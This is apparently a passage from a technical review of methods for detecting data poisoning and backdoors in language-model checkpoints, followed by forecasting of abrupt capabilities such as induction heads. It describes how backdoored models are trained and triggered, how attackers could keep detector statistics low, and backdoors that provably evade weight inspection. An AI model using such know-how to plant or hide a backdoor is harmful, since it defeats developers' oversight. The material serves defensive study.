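In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) tested an attack with no visibly harmful content. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, a small older language model, to agree with users' false statements, and another to correct them. They then had the first copy generate lists of random numbers and fine-tuned the second on between 100 and 8,000 of these lists. For each poisoned model, they trained a control on the same number of lists from the original GPT-2. After about 250 poisoned lists, the model agreed with false statements about 94% of the time, according to an automatic measure of text similarity.

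Vir and Bhatnagar then plotted how far each layer had moved, using the Frobenius norm (the Euclidean norm of a matrix's entries). The plots for the poisoned and control models looked nearly identical. Each model ended about 40 to 45 from the starting point, and the two were about 35 apart.

They interpret this as the poison causing only a small deviation from normal fine-tuning, but the distances do not support calling it small. Two models that each moved 42.5 in perpendicular directions would be 60 apart, and a separation of 35 corresponds to an angle of about 50 degrees. The poison may not have caused that angle, since two clean runs can also end far apart. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4B model on mathematics twice, using the same method but different seeds. The cosine between the two weight changes was at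 most 0.36, so if the changes were equally long, the models were at least 13% further from each other than from the base. Their adapters started from random values, which makes the seed matter more than it would in training the whole model. Still, determining how much of the 35 comes from poison would require a second control run.

Vir and Bhatnagar also reduced the weights to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. The poisoned and control models moved in opposite directions along the second dimension. This is weak evidence of poisoning, because with only two training paths in the plot, one of the main directions will tend to be whatever separates them.

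### Why the two studies disagree

Differences in the training data probably explain much of the disagreement. In *SilentCall*, half of the examples teach a command that the clean model never sees. In *Subliminal Corruption*, both models learn to produce lists of numbers, and the poisoned lists differ from the others only in faint statistical patterns. The clean model therefore learns nearly the same task, so its weights should move nearly as far.

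The comparison also depends on how the clean twin was trained. Vir and Bhatnagar trained both models on the same number of examples. In *SilentCall*, the clean model had half as many examples as the poisoned one and a shorter learning-rate schedule, which may explain some of the poisoned model's excess movement.

The statistics also differ in sensitivity. The largest KS value comes from the single most affected matrix. In the 4B model, this was a part of layer 3 where the ratio was 2.20. The same part of layer 1 had a ratio of only 1.11, which would be easy to miss on a colour-coded plot. *SilentCall* found its largest values in early feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) also reports large differences between a clean and a poisoned LLaMA model in feed-forward layers, and in the embedding layer,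 which turns tokens into numbers. But it uses the raw norm, which tends to grow with matrix size, and these are the model's largest matrices.

### Several clean runs

A better test needs several clean runs with the same recipe. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained four clean adapters at each of two model sizes. The adapters, all trained for 200 steps, classified prompts as malicious or harmless, and the backdoor made the poisoned ones accept any prompt that began with a particular citation. The statistic that worked best was the standard deviation, across 196 matrices, of the norm of each matrix's change, adjusted for the matrix's size. It measures how unevenly the update was spread over the model.

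| | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase from poison | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Standard deviation of clean runs, relative to their mean | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| Increase in standard deviations | 4.2 | 0.26 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.64 |

AUROC is the probability that the statistic ranks a random poisoned model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. At 1.5B, all 30 poisoned adapters in the main comparison scored higher than all four clean ones. The increase was much smaller than in *SilentCall*, but it was easy to detect because the clean runs were so alike. At 7B, differences between seeds obscured the increase, and none of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried had an AUROC above 0.70.

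With 15 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 96% of the time in the 7B model and 31% of the time in the 1.5B model. A 1.5B adapter trained with only three poisoned examples scored above every clean one, although its backdoor never worked. The size of the weight change is therefore a poor guide to whether the model is dangerous.

Training the clean twin with the same seed would remove some of the noise, and a developer can do this more easily than an outside auditor. But it may not remove enough, because for one seed at 7B, the statistic went up and down without a clear trend as the number of poisoned examples rose from 3 to 15.

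The best statistic also changed with the model. On a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the statistic that had worked perfectly on the 1.5B model had an AUROC of 0.56. Four others separated the clean and poisoned adapters perfectly, but there were only three of each. Any one statistic has a one in 20 chance of ranking all three poisoned adapters highest by luck, so one such success among 19 statistics would be unsurprising.

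### Would these differences trigger an alarm?

*SilentCall* has no measure of ordinary variation, so the table uses figures from other sources to convert the paper's ratios into rough standard deviations. These are Lelle's two figures for clean runs and the 36% variation between late Pythia checkpoints. They belong to different statistics, and the 36% figure is probably too pessimistic for a chart with the trend removed.

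| Ratio in *SilentCall* | 1.1% variation | 3.4% variation | 36% variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (activations, 4B) | 3.8σ | 1.2σ | 0.1σ |
| 1.20 (activations, 8B) | 19σ | 5.8σ | 0.6σ |
| 1.25 (weights, 8B, matched steps) | 24σ | 7.3σ | 0.7σ |
| 1.95 (weights, 4B, matched steps) | 90σ | 28σ | 2.6σ |

Both weight ratios would exceed five-sigma limits if clean runs vary as little as Lelle's did, but neither would reach three sigma if they vary as much as the Pythia checkpoints. An attack that used less poison would also be harder to detect. With 1,000 poisoned examples and 3,181 clean ones, poison makes up 24% of the data instead of 50%. If the effect shrank in proportion, the 8B ratio would fall from 1.25 to about 1.12, or 3.5 sigma at 3.4% variation. In the pretraining experiments, poison made up a far smaller share of the data than 24%.

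The low variation also depends on knowing the training recipe. Nikolich and colleagues found that raising the learning rate tenfold made the weight change about three times as large. At that rate, a 60% higher learning rate would be enough to produce the 25% increase seen at 8B. Three similar fine-tuning methods moved the weights by about the same amount, within 7% of one another, but reinforcement learning on the model's own answers moved them only a tenth as far. Ignoring such differences can cause false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that a test that didn't correct for them flagged two of six clean models. This is mainly a problem for outsiders, because a developer monitoring its own run knows these settings.

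*SilentCall* made its clean twin by leaving out the poisoned half of the data, which a developer who needs a monitor can't do because they don't know which data is poisoned. They could instead train a twin on separately vetted data, but none of these experiments measured how much extra variation that would add.

The experiments also compare each model with its starting point, while a checkpoint monitor compares it with the previous checkpoint. Suppose a model moves one unit per checkpoint in a straight line, and poison that begins after the tenth checkpoint makes the next move 25% longer. The distance from the start is 11.25 instead of 11, an increase of about 2%, but the distance from the previous checkpoint rises by 25%. Distances between successive checkpoints are therefore much better for catching poison that starts partway through training. These experiments used poisoned data from the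 first step, so they contain no such jump to measure.

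## Reading the direction of a weight change

The direction of an update may reveal poison that its length does not, because clean and poisoned models can move almost equally far from their starting point and still end up in different places. In the earlier example of a burst of poisoned batches, five poisoned steps in the same direction, among 1,000 steps of length 1, increased the distance between two checkpoints by only 1%. Suppose the monitor knows this direction and measures only the movement along it. The poisoned steps contribute 5 to that movement. If the ordinary steps point in random directions among d dimensions, their combined contribution averages zero, with a standard deviation of about √(1,000/d). For a million dimensions that is about 0.03, so the poisoned steps' contribution is more than 150 standard deviations above zero.

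Detection is harder in real training, because ordinary updates concentrate in far fewer directions than there are weights. With only 100 dimensions, the standard deviation would be 3.2, and the poison would be only 1.6 standard deviations. Monitoring also requires knowing the poison's direction, which researchers have tried to find in the weight change itself, in models trained on known attacks, and in the model's vocabulary.

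### Watching the strongest directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take the directions from the weight change. For each weight matrix they monitor, they subtract the base model's version from the fine-tuned one and split the difference ΔW into simple parts, using singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern v in the matrix's input and adds one pattern u to its output, with strength σ. The strongest parts come first, so the first few describe the largest changes from fine-tuning.

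A trigger should produce a strong part of the weight change. Suppose training repeatedly adjusts a matrix M to improve its output Mv for one input v. The gradient at every step is some vector multiplied by vᵀ, so the steps add up to a single part of the form σuvᵀ. A trigger that appears in many poisoned examples gives the matrix similar inputs each time, so its effects should accumulate in a few strong parts. Ordinary text varies more, which spreads its effects over more parts.

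Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest output patterns from each of two matrices per layer, giving 40 directions per layer. They then run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine between each direction and the model's activations. A later input raises an alarm if the cosine for any of its tokens falls outside one of these ranges, and that range then widens to include the new value.

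If a new conversation resembles the n − 1 earlier ones, it has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t ranges to check, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. The method monitors 29 of the tested models' 32 layers and keeps separate ranges for the user's text and the model's, for a total of 2,320. With 45,000 calibration conversations, the limit is about 10%. The actual rates were below 1%, partly because the method ignores values only slightly outside a range, and probably also because an odd conversation tends to fall outside several ranges at once.

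| How the backdoor was trained | Triggered conversations flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters, five backdoors | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, average for each of three trigger types | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback, five models | 99–100% | 0.5–0.8% |

The 67% comes from an adapter with three alternative triggers, two of which were "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that these words were too common in the calibration conversations. But when they trained a similar adapter with three rare triggers, the method still flagged only 70% of triggered conversations, so common words probably explain little of the low detection rate.

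The timing of detection matters more for checkpoint monitoring than these totals. In the full fine-tuning experiments, the researchers saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and the backdoors became reliable at around step 250. For two of the three trigger types, the method already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100. For the third, it flagged 71% to 84% at step 100 and all of them from step 300 onward. The weights can therefore contain a usable sign of a backdoor before it works reliably. However, half of the training examples contained the trigger, far more than a careful attacker would use.

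The method depends heavily on subtracting the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied it directly to the fine-tuned weights of the five models from the reinforcement-learning experiments, it still caught every triggered prompt for two of them. For the other three, it flagged between 7% and 45% of triggered conversations at a false-alarm rate of about 10%, which for the worst model was no better than chance. A developer always has an earlier checkpoint to subtract, unlike someone who downloads a finished model. Subtracting the previous checkpoint instead of the base model would isolate what changed during one interval, but Zhong and Raghunathan did not test this in these experiments.

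These results also support measuring direction rather than distance. For comparison, the researchers measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations for each prompt and flagged the prompts with the largest movement. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, this caught at least 96% of triggered prompts in two models, but only 12%, 20% and 52% in the other three. It also flagged between 39% and 85% of harmful prompts that had no trigger, because the same fine-tuning had taught the models to refuse such prompts, which also moved the activations a long way. Measuring separate directions can distinguish these two effects of fine-tuning, which a single distance combines.

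However, the method flags inputs rather than checkpoints, so it finds nothing if nobody uses the trigger during testing. Developers can instead inspect the conversations at the extremes of each direction, which may show what a model learned in fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan did this for three open models and found directions associated with writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They could check the training data for one of the models, OLMo, and such prompts made up only about 0.1% of it. Politics made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the same data, yet they found no direction for it. Developers therefore cannot rely on a topic leaving a recognizable direction, although even a small amount of data sometimes does.

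### Comparing an update with known examples

A developer who knows what kind of harmful training to look for can use examples of that training to detect it. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose TRACE, which compares an update from unknown training with updates from known training. For each base model, they trained reference adapters on three kinds of data: answers that comply with harmful requests, refusals of such requests, and ordinary chat, mathematics and programming.

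TRACE measures the similarity of two updates by their inner product. It multiplies the two changes to each weight and adds up the products. The result is large and positive if both updates push the weights the same way, and close to zero if they are unrelated. The method averages the harmful reference updates into a prototype μ_C. A second prototype, μ_N, lies halfway between the average refusal update and the average ordinary one. TRACE then approximates the unknown update x as a mixture

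x ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

with the two coefficients that make the squared error smallest, neither of them negative. The score is the harmful coefficient's share of the total:

s_H = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

Take a model with only two weights, with μ_C = (1, 2), μ_N = (3, 1) and an unknown update x = (5, 5). The inner products are μ_C·μ_C = 5, μ_C·μ_N = 5, μ_N·μ_N = 10, x·μ_C = 15 and x·μ_N = 20. The best coefficients solve

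5γ_C + 5γ_N = 15

5γ_C + 10γ_N = 20

which gives γ_C = 2 and γ_N = 1, so s_H is 2/3. If the update were twice as long, both coefficients would double and the score would stay the same. The update (7, 1) has exactly the same length as (5, 5), but its best fit has γ_C = 0, so its score is 0. A chart of update lengths could not tell these two updates apart.

To test the score, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion weights on sets of 100 examples, with 19 shares of harmful data from 0% to 100% and ten runs for each. They compared the ranking by s_H with the ranking by harmful share using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly. The correlation was between 0.986 and 0.992 in all four models.

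To test whether the score depended only on how many harmful requests the training data contained, the researchers trained pairs of models on identical prompts, in the same order and with the same seed, and changed only the answers to the harmful ones. One model in each pair learned to comply and the other to refuse. The complying models scored higher almost every time, so the score reflects what the model learned to do and not just the topic. The table gives the AUROC for this test and three others, averaged over the four models.

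| Test | Length of the update | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Compliance or refusal on the same prompts | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Harmful data from a source not used for the references | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Newly assembled data | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The last two tests left out harmful shares below 5%, which probably explains why TRACE did better on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. TRACE and the length of the update differ most when the harmful share is small. With one harmful example among 100, length had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance, and TRACE had 0.72. With five, length had 0.61 and TRACE had 0.995. Length became a good detector only when most of the data was harmful.

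TRACE also has a practical advantage for monitoring a run over time. Bao and colleagues scored checkpoints after 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 steps. The updates grew substantially longer as training continued, but s_H stayed flat or fell in six of the eight combinations of model and harmless training. Control charts need a stable mean, so s_H suits them better than distance from the starting model, which keeps growing.

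An alarm would still need a threshold for each model. With no harmful data, the average score was 0.10 in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and 0.15 in one with 32 billion. Changing the learning rate, the number of steps or the adapter settings hardly affected the ranking by harmful share, but moved the scores up or down. A threshold set on one recipe may therefore not work on another, even if the correlation or AUROC within the first recipe is high.

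### Why TRACE misses backdoors

The score s_H follows the share of harmful data much more closely than the number of harmful examples. Bao and colleagues varied the two separately, using datasets of 50, 100 and 200 examples. The share alone explained 92% to 97% of the variation in s_H, compared with 61% to 76% for the number of harmful examples. When they kept the share fixed and changed the dataset's size fourfold, the score moved by about 0.01 on average.

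This experiment cannot separate the effect of the share of harmful examples from the effect of total exposure to them. Every run had 100 steps, so models with smaller datasets saw each harmful example more often, and the total number of times a model trained on harmful text depended only on the share. The share is still the more likely explanation, because the formula divides by γ_C + γ_N, which removes anything that strengthens both coefficients equally.

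Backdoors are different, since their success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. If 90 examples are enough, they make up 9% of a fine-tuning set of 1,000 but only 0.09% of a set of 100,000. Even if TRACE detected poisoned examples as well as it detects harmful answers, the backdoor would be easy to find in the small set and much harder to find in the large one. Longer training might help somewhat, since in runs on 10,000 examples, 1% harmful data was enough for the complying model to score higher than its refusing twin in all six pairs.

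TRACE does not detect backdoors on its own. The researchers fine-tuned models to give toxic answers after a trigger, using data that was between 1% and 50% poisoned. The original method had an AUROC of 0.232, so it usually scored backdoored models lower than clean ones. When at least a quarter of the data was poisoned, every backdoored model scored lower than every clean one. A developer who treated high scores as a sign of a backdoor would have judged the most heavily poisoned models to be the safest.

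This is probably because s_H only describes an update's position between two prototypes. An update that goes mostly in a third direction still receives a score, based on its small overlap with each prototype. The fitting error might show that an update resembles neither prototype, but the score does not use that error.

Bao and colleagues then added a third prototype, made from 24 backdoored models for each base model. This raised the average AUROC to 0.721, but it ranged from 0.990 for the Qwen model to 0.563 for OLMo, barely better than chance. With only eight backdoored references, the average was about 0.35. This was also an easy case for the defender, because the references and the test models shared a trigger and a source of toxic answers, whereas a real attacker's trigger would be unknown. Adding the prototype slightly reduced the AUROC on the method's original task, distinguishing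 harmful from ordinary training, from 0.91 to 0.87.

Given these results, TRACE is better suited to detecting a broad change in what a model is learning, such as fine-tuning that weakens its refusals, than to detecting a narrow backdoor. Developers should also test a detector on the attack it is meant to catch, because success on one kind of harmful training is weak evidence of success on another.

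### Finding the trigger in the weights

Khilar presents a method that needs no examples of attacks and tries to name the trigger itself. The idea is that a model which has learned to watch for a word must have changed how its early layers respond to that word. For every token k in the vocabulary, the method computes

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

where ΔW is the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a clean fine-tuned model, and x(k) is what the matrix receives as input when token k comes last in a short piece of text. The developer obtains x(k) by running the trusted base model, so the suspect model never has to run. The method averages σ(k) over related matrices in a layer.

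A large σ(k) means that the two models differ strongly in how that layer responds to the token. But the raw values are nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the data. Two clean models with unrelated training gave token scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tunes several clean models from the same base, computes σ(k) for every pair of them, and standardises the suspect's score:

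z(k) = (σ(k) − clean mean for k) / clean standard deviation for k

Suppose a common word scores 50 in the suspect model, against a clean mean of 49 and a standard deviation of 2. Its z is 0.5. If "ledger" scores 12, against a clean mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, its z is 8, so it ranks far above the common word despite its much lower raw score. The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and reports the top token with at least three letters.

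In the experiments, small models learned to answer questions about capital cities. When a prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored models agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested. The training data also paired honest answers with other phrases that shared a word with the trigger, so the method could not succeed just by noticing an unusual opening. The method's top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, each with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Khilar had fixed the formula before inventing these triggers. In an earlier comparison on three backdoors, the standardised score found all three triggers, while the raw score found none.

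The main problem with comparing checkpoints by their outputs is that the test passages rarely contain the trigger. A candidate word could solve this, because the developer can add it to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes. False alarms are also much easier to deal with than those from a distance chart, because testing one word takes minutes.

The 14 successes came under favourable conditions. Each trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples, and both models had fewer than 400 million weights. The method can't identify a trigger that consists only of digits, so it would probably miss a date like the one in *SilentCall*. It also finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every weight that the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model,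 the method identified the trigger even though later training had already destroyed the backdoor. An alarm from this method is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a model is dangerous or show how to repair it.

An attacker who knows which statistic a developer uses can also train the model to keep that statistic low, and so defeat the method.

### False alarms from a different recipe

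The same statistic can serve as a plain alarm. Khilar set the threshold at the highest z of any held-out clean model, and every backdoored model exceeded it. The test also flagged two of six clean models, which scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Khilar had trained both at a quarter of the usual learning rate.

The likely explanation is that clean models share much of their weight change. Suppose fine-tuning on this task normally moves the weights 10 units in some common direction. Subtracting one clean model from another then leaves 10 − 10 = 0, so there seems to be no movement in that direction. A clean model trained at a quarter of the learning rate might move only 2.5 units. Subtracting the reference leaves 2.5 − 10 = −7.5, which looks highly abnormal even though the model only learned less.

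Khilar corrected for this by rescaling each model's weight change to the typical length for clean models before subtracting. In the example, multiplying 2.5 by 4 restores the 10 and removes the difference. The corrected method flagged none of the six clean models and still flagged every backdoored model in the test. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a method with a true rate of 39% would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

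This kind of mismatch is normal for checkpoints because the learning rate changes throughout the run. Rescaling should remove much of the effect, but it would not help with a planned change in the data mixture, which alters the direction as well.

Clean models for comparison would also be harder to get in pretraining. Khilar's method needs at least six clean fine-tuned models, one as the reference and five to measure normal variation. Training them takes little computation when the model is small and the task is short. Repeating a pretraining interval six times on trusted data would take a lot of computation. Earlier intervals of the same run might serve instead, but they come from different points in the schedule and may contain poisoned data too.

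### Weight analysis in larger models

TrojAI was a US intelligence community research programme that held competitions in detecting backdoors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when a set of reference models is available. It is much less effective on large, complex models, because the traces of a backdoor are no longer statistically significant. As models grew during the programme, trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, was arguably more successful. But it requires much more computation, and the number of possible text triggers is enormous.

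One team trained a classifier to distinguish clean models from poisoned ones using simple statistics of their weights, such as averages, norms and singular values. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.99 in the first malware-detection round and 0.75 on models that locate objects in images. When the dataset and trigger type were held fixed, it was less accurate on larger models. The team attributes this to attackers being able to spread a backdoor over many tiny changes in a large model, while a small model needs larger, more visible ones. They advise caution about this trend because larger models also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more training examples, and because different architectures are not strictly comparable.

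Lelle's adapters were also much easier to detect at 1.5 billion weights than at 7 billion. TRACE, however, perfectly separated adapters trained on 5% harmful data from clean ones in Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights, although there were only three harmful runs for each model. Model size may therefore matter less when the defender has references for the right kind of training. But the larger Qwen model is less than a tenth of the size of the K2 Team's largest model, and TRACE detects harmful answers more easily than backdoors.

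TrojAI also tested whether subtracting a reference model helps a classifier that uses individual weights. Subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.97 for models that answer questions about a text, and from 0.90 to 0.96 in one of the two object-detection rounds. In the other four rounds it made little or no difference. The benefit was much smaller than Zhong and Raghunathan found, probably because TrojAI's classifier had training examples. A classifier trained on more than a hundred labelled models with the same starting weights can learn to treat those weights as a constant, but a monitor with a single suspect model has to subtract them.

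In another result from the programme, comparing weights position by position gave an AUROC of only 0.54 for one kind of image classifier, because models trained from different random weights order their neurons differently. Sorting the weights by size first, which discards their positions, raised the AUROC to 0.87. Developers have an advantage over outside auditors here, because training normally keeps each neuron in its place between successive checkpoints of one run. A developer can therefore compare directions without discarding the weights' positions.

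Reese and colleagues also describe "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that a model develops from ordinary data. A model might learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit this shortcut like a planted trigger. Correctly detecting a hidden trigger therefore does not show that somebody put it there.

### Backdoors that no test of the weights can find

Some backdoors provably cannot be found by examining a model's weights. As Khilar recounts, Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can plant such a backdoor in certain simple two-layer networks. Their proof assumes that some mathematical problems used in cryptography and statistics cannot be solved efficiently. An auditor who could reliably tell the backdoored network from a clean one would have solved one of these problems. Choudhary and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of result to pretrained image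 networks.

Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) proved a stronger result for a class of deep networks. In their construction, the weights of a backdoored network follow almost the same probability distribution as those of a clean one. The weights therefore contain practically no evidence of the backdoor, and no amount of computation helps an auditor. The same limits apply to methods that try to recover the trigger, since anyone who found the trigger could confirm the backdoor by testing it.

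All of these theorems assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, as an insider who can replace a checkpoint file could. An outsider who can only add documents to the training data doesn't fit this assumption, because they have to rely on ordinary training to create the backdoor from examples.

Kaneko (2026) argues that this difference matters. A backdoored model must contain a check for the trigger in its input. If the backdoor came from poisoned data, the model learned this check from examples. Poisoned data can't install a check that is too hard to learn, and according to Kaneko, a defender with the weights can reconstruct any check the model can learn this way. Backdoors installed through data alone may therefore be easier to find than the theorems suggest.

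Khilar considers the recovered triggers an example of this argument. But a fixed two-word phrase is among the easiest conditions for a model to learn, and a condition such as a conversation's topic would be much harder to identify from a ranking of single tokens.

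## Detecting sudden changes in capability and behaviour

When a model gains an ability or changes its behaviour without an attacker causing it, the change appears on ordinary inputs and is in that respect easier to detect than a backdoor. However, the loss may hardly change when this happens.

### Abrupt abilities behind a smooth loss

The best-studied example is the induction head. In a language model, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that copies patterns by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and making the token that followed it more likely. After several mentions of "Mrs Dursley", a model with induction heads therefore predicts "Dursley" when "Mrs" appears again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that this takes two heads in different layers.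 A previous-token head first marks each position with the token before it, and the induction head uses these marks to find the position to copy from.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text measures how much a model gains from longer context. As the heads formed, this gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training.

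This change leaves a small bump in the loss curve, but most new abilities don't. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so an ability that matters for few tokens barely affects it. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the loss on those tokens suddenly drops from 3 to 1, the average loss falls by 0.0002. Many such drops at different times also add up to a smooth curve. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that abrupt improvements happen throughout training and that averaging hides them.

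To find these improvements, they split the change in loss between two checkpoints by example and by direction in the weights. To a first approximation, the part that belongs to a direction b is

(gradient along b) × (movement along b)

Splitting the change in loss by direction in weight space can reveal changes that cancel out in the total. For example, if the weights move 0.1 along each of two directions with gradients of −3 and 2.9, the loss changes by −0.3 and +0.29, a net fall of only 0.01. In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves revealed only the position of each digit, while grouping them by the curves for individual directions also revealed carrying. The method could therefore find changes that nobody thought to test for. But it chooses its directions using checkpoints from the whole run, so in this form it is better suited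 to investigating a run afterwards than to monitoring it live.

Because some abrupt changes are normal, a monitor needs to know when to expect them. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of steps U before induction heads start to form:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C the number of tokens in a sequence. Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each give about 390 steps. Doubling the batch size would lower that by 23%, while the size of the model makes no significant difference. A transition at an unusual time might be a warning sign, but only if the developer allows for the recipe.

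*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that the 1B Pythia model also learned grammar early, with accuracy on grammar tests rising from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens (roughly steps 60 to 2,000). Much of this period is warmup, when neighbouring checkpoints differ so much that a chart of the total distance between them could not isolate the change in grammar.

### Forecasting a transition from its precursor

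A warning before an ability appears would be more useful than one afterwards. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether the previous-token head could give this warning for induction heads, since it has to form first. He trained 30 small two-layer transformers, with the same configuration but different random seeds, on an artificial language in which sequences often repeated. He counted the ability as present once a model gave repeated random tokens at least about seven times the probability it gave new ones (a difference of 2 in natural-log units).

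The models reached this point between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In every run, the previous-token head formed before the transition, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the time to the transition. The order in which the 30 runs formed this head matched the order in which they went through the transition almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

For comparison, Howe set an alarm on the training loss, using the best threshold chosen with hindsight. This alarm ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it came 25 steps late. A high rank correlation alone therefore doesn't show that an alarm predicts an event, because the alarm may only detect the event once it is under way.

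The timing varied only modestly between runs, so always guessing the middle of the range, about step 6,525, would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps. The precursor still allowed much tighter forecasts. Howe used half of the runs to set an interval from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and it contained the transition in all 15 of the others. He then tested the rule unchanged on new runs, and the interval contained the transition in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

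A developer would need to measure the precursor often to benefit from this. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, about half of a 975-step warning would pass, on average, before the next checkpoint.

### Control runs in which the ability cannot form

Measuring a false-alarm rate reliably requires runs in which the ability never appears. Howe therefore trained ten models on the same language without any repetition, so that copying didn't help, and five models with only one layer, which cannot form the two-step circuit. The precursor rule raised no false alarms in these 15 runs. Howe had expected the precursor to form in the ten runs without repetition, but its score never exceeded 0.061, well below the alarm threshold of 0.10. In this language, the next token depended only on the current one, so a previous-token head was useful only when there was something to copy.

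He then designed a second language in which the next token also depended on the one before the current token. This made previous-token heads useful on their own, and they formed even where induction heads could not. As Howe had predicted, the simple rule raised a false alarm in all ten control runs. A combined rule required the precursor and an early improvement in copying to appear at the same evaluation. It raised no false alarms in the control runs. In the ten runs where the ability formed, it gave a median lead of 1,900 steps and ranked the transitions perfectly.

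Across all of the experiments, the combined rule raised no alarms in 33 control runs. If the true false-alarm rate per run is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³³

which is 5% when p is 8.7%. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, at the usual 95% confidence. The ten runs in the harder language are the more relevant test, and on their own they allow a rate of up to 26%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 control runs without an alarm. That is feasible for models that train on a single gaming graphics card, as Howe's did, but not for large ones.

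### What happens when the recipe changes

Howe also studied 466 runs of small models that showed grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get unseen ones right. In one set of experiments, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, 60% of the delay, with few false alarms. Its warning time fell sharply when Howe tested it on runs with changes to the training method, such as a limit on the size of the weights. These changes disturbed the same measurements that had prevented false alarms on harmless runs.

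A simpler probe of what the model had learned still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms. Howe got a better compromise by combining this probe with a range of weight norms taken from earlier work on how grokking happens. The combination gave 12,400 steps of warning under the same changes. Limits based on an understood mechanism may therefore transfer to a new recipe better than limits fitted to old runs, although the evidence comes from a very simple task.

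The forecasts for induction heads had a similar weakness. Halving the learning rate stretched the gap between the precursor and the ability by a factor of 2.27, and halving the batch size stretched it by 2.35, so the fixed interval would have failed. Across 80 runs with various settings, however, the precursor appeared after a median of 84.3% of the time to the transition. This gives a multiplicative rule:

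time of transition ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

with a range of 1.11 to 1.36. An alarm at step 5,000 would predict a transition near step 5,950, and between 5,550 and 6,800 at the outside. Howe found this rule after seeing the data, then tested it on five new runs with a learning rate he had not used before. All five fell within the range. That is encouraging, but five successes are compatible with a rule that is right only 55% of the time.

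Applying any of this to dangerous abilities would require knowing what forms inside the model before they appear. Induction heads have a known precursor, but most abilities that worry developers do not. Howe also tried a spectral measure that didn't require this knowledge. It initially seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning for grokking, but then raised false alarms on new control runs. In individual runs, it had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training method rather than the approaching ability.

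In public checkpoints from five Pythia models, the precursor to induction heads had already formed at about step 512, and induction heads were present by step 1,000. This supports the order of events, but the checkpoints can't test forecasts for individual runs because all five models shared a batch size and sequence length and made the transition in the same interval. The smallest model later lost much of its induction ability, so developers should also watch for decreases in capability.

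### Searching for changes in grammar

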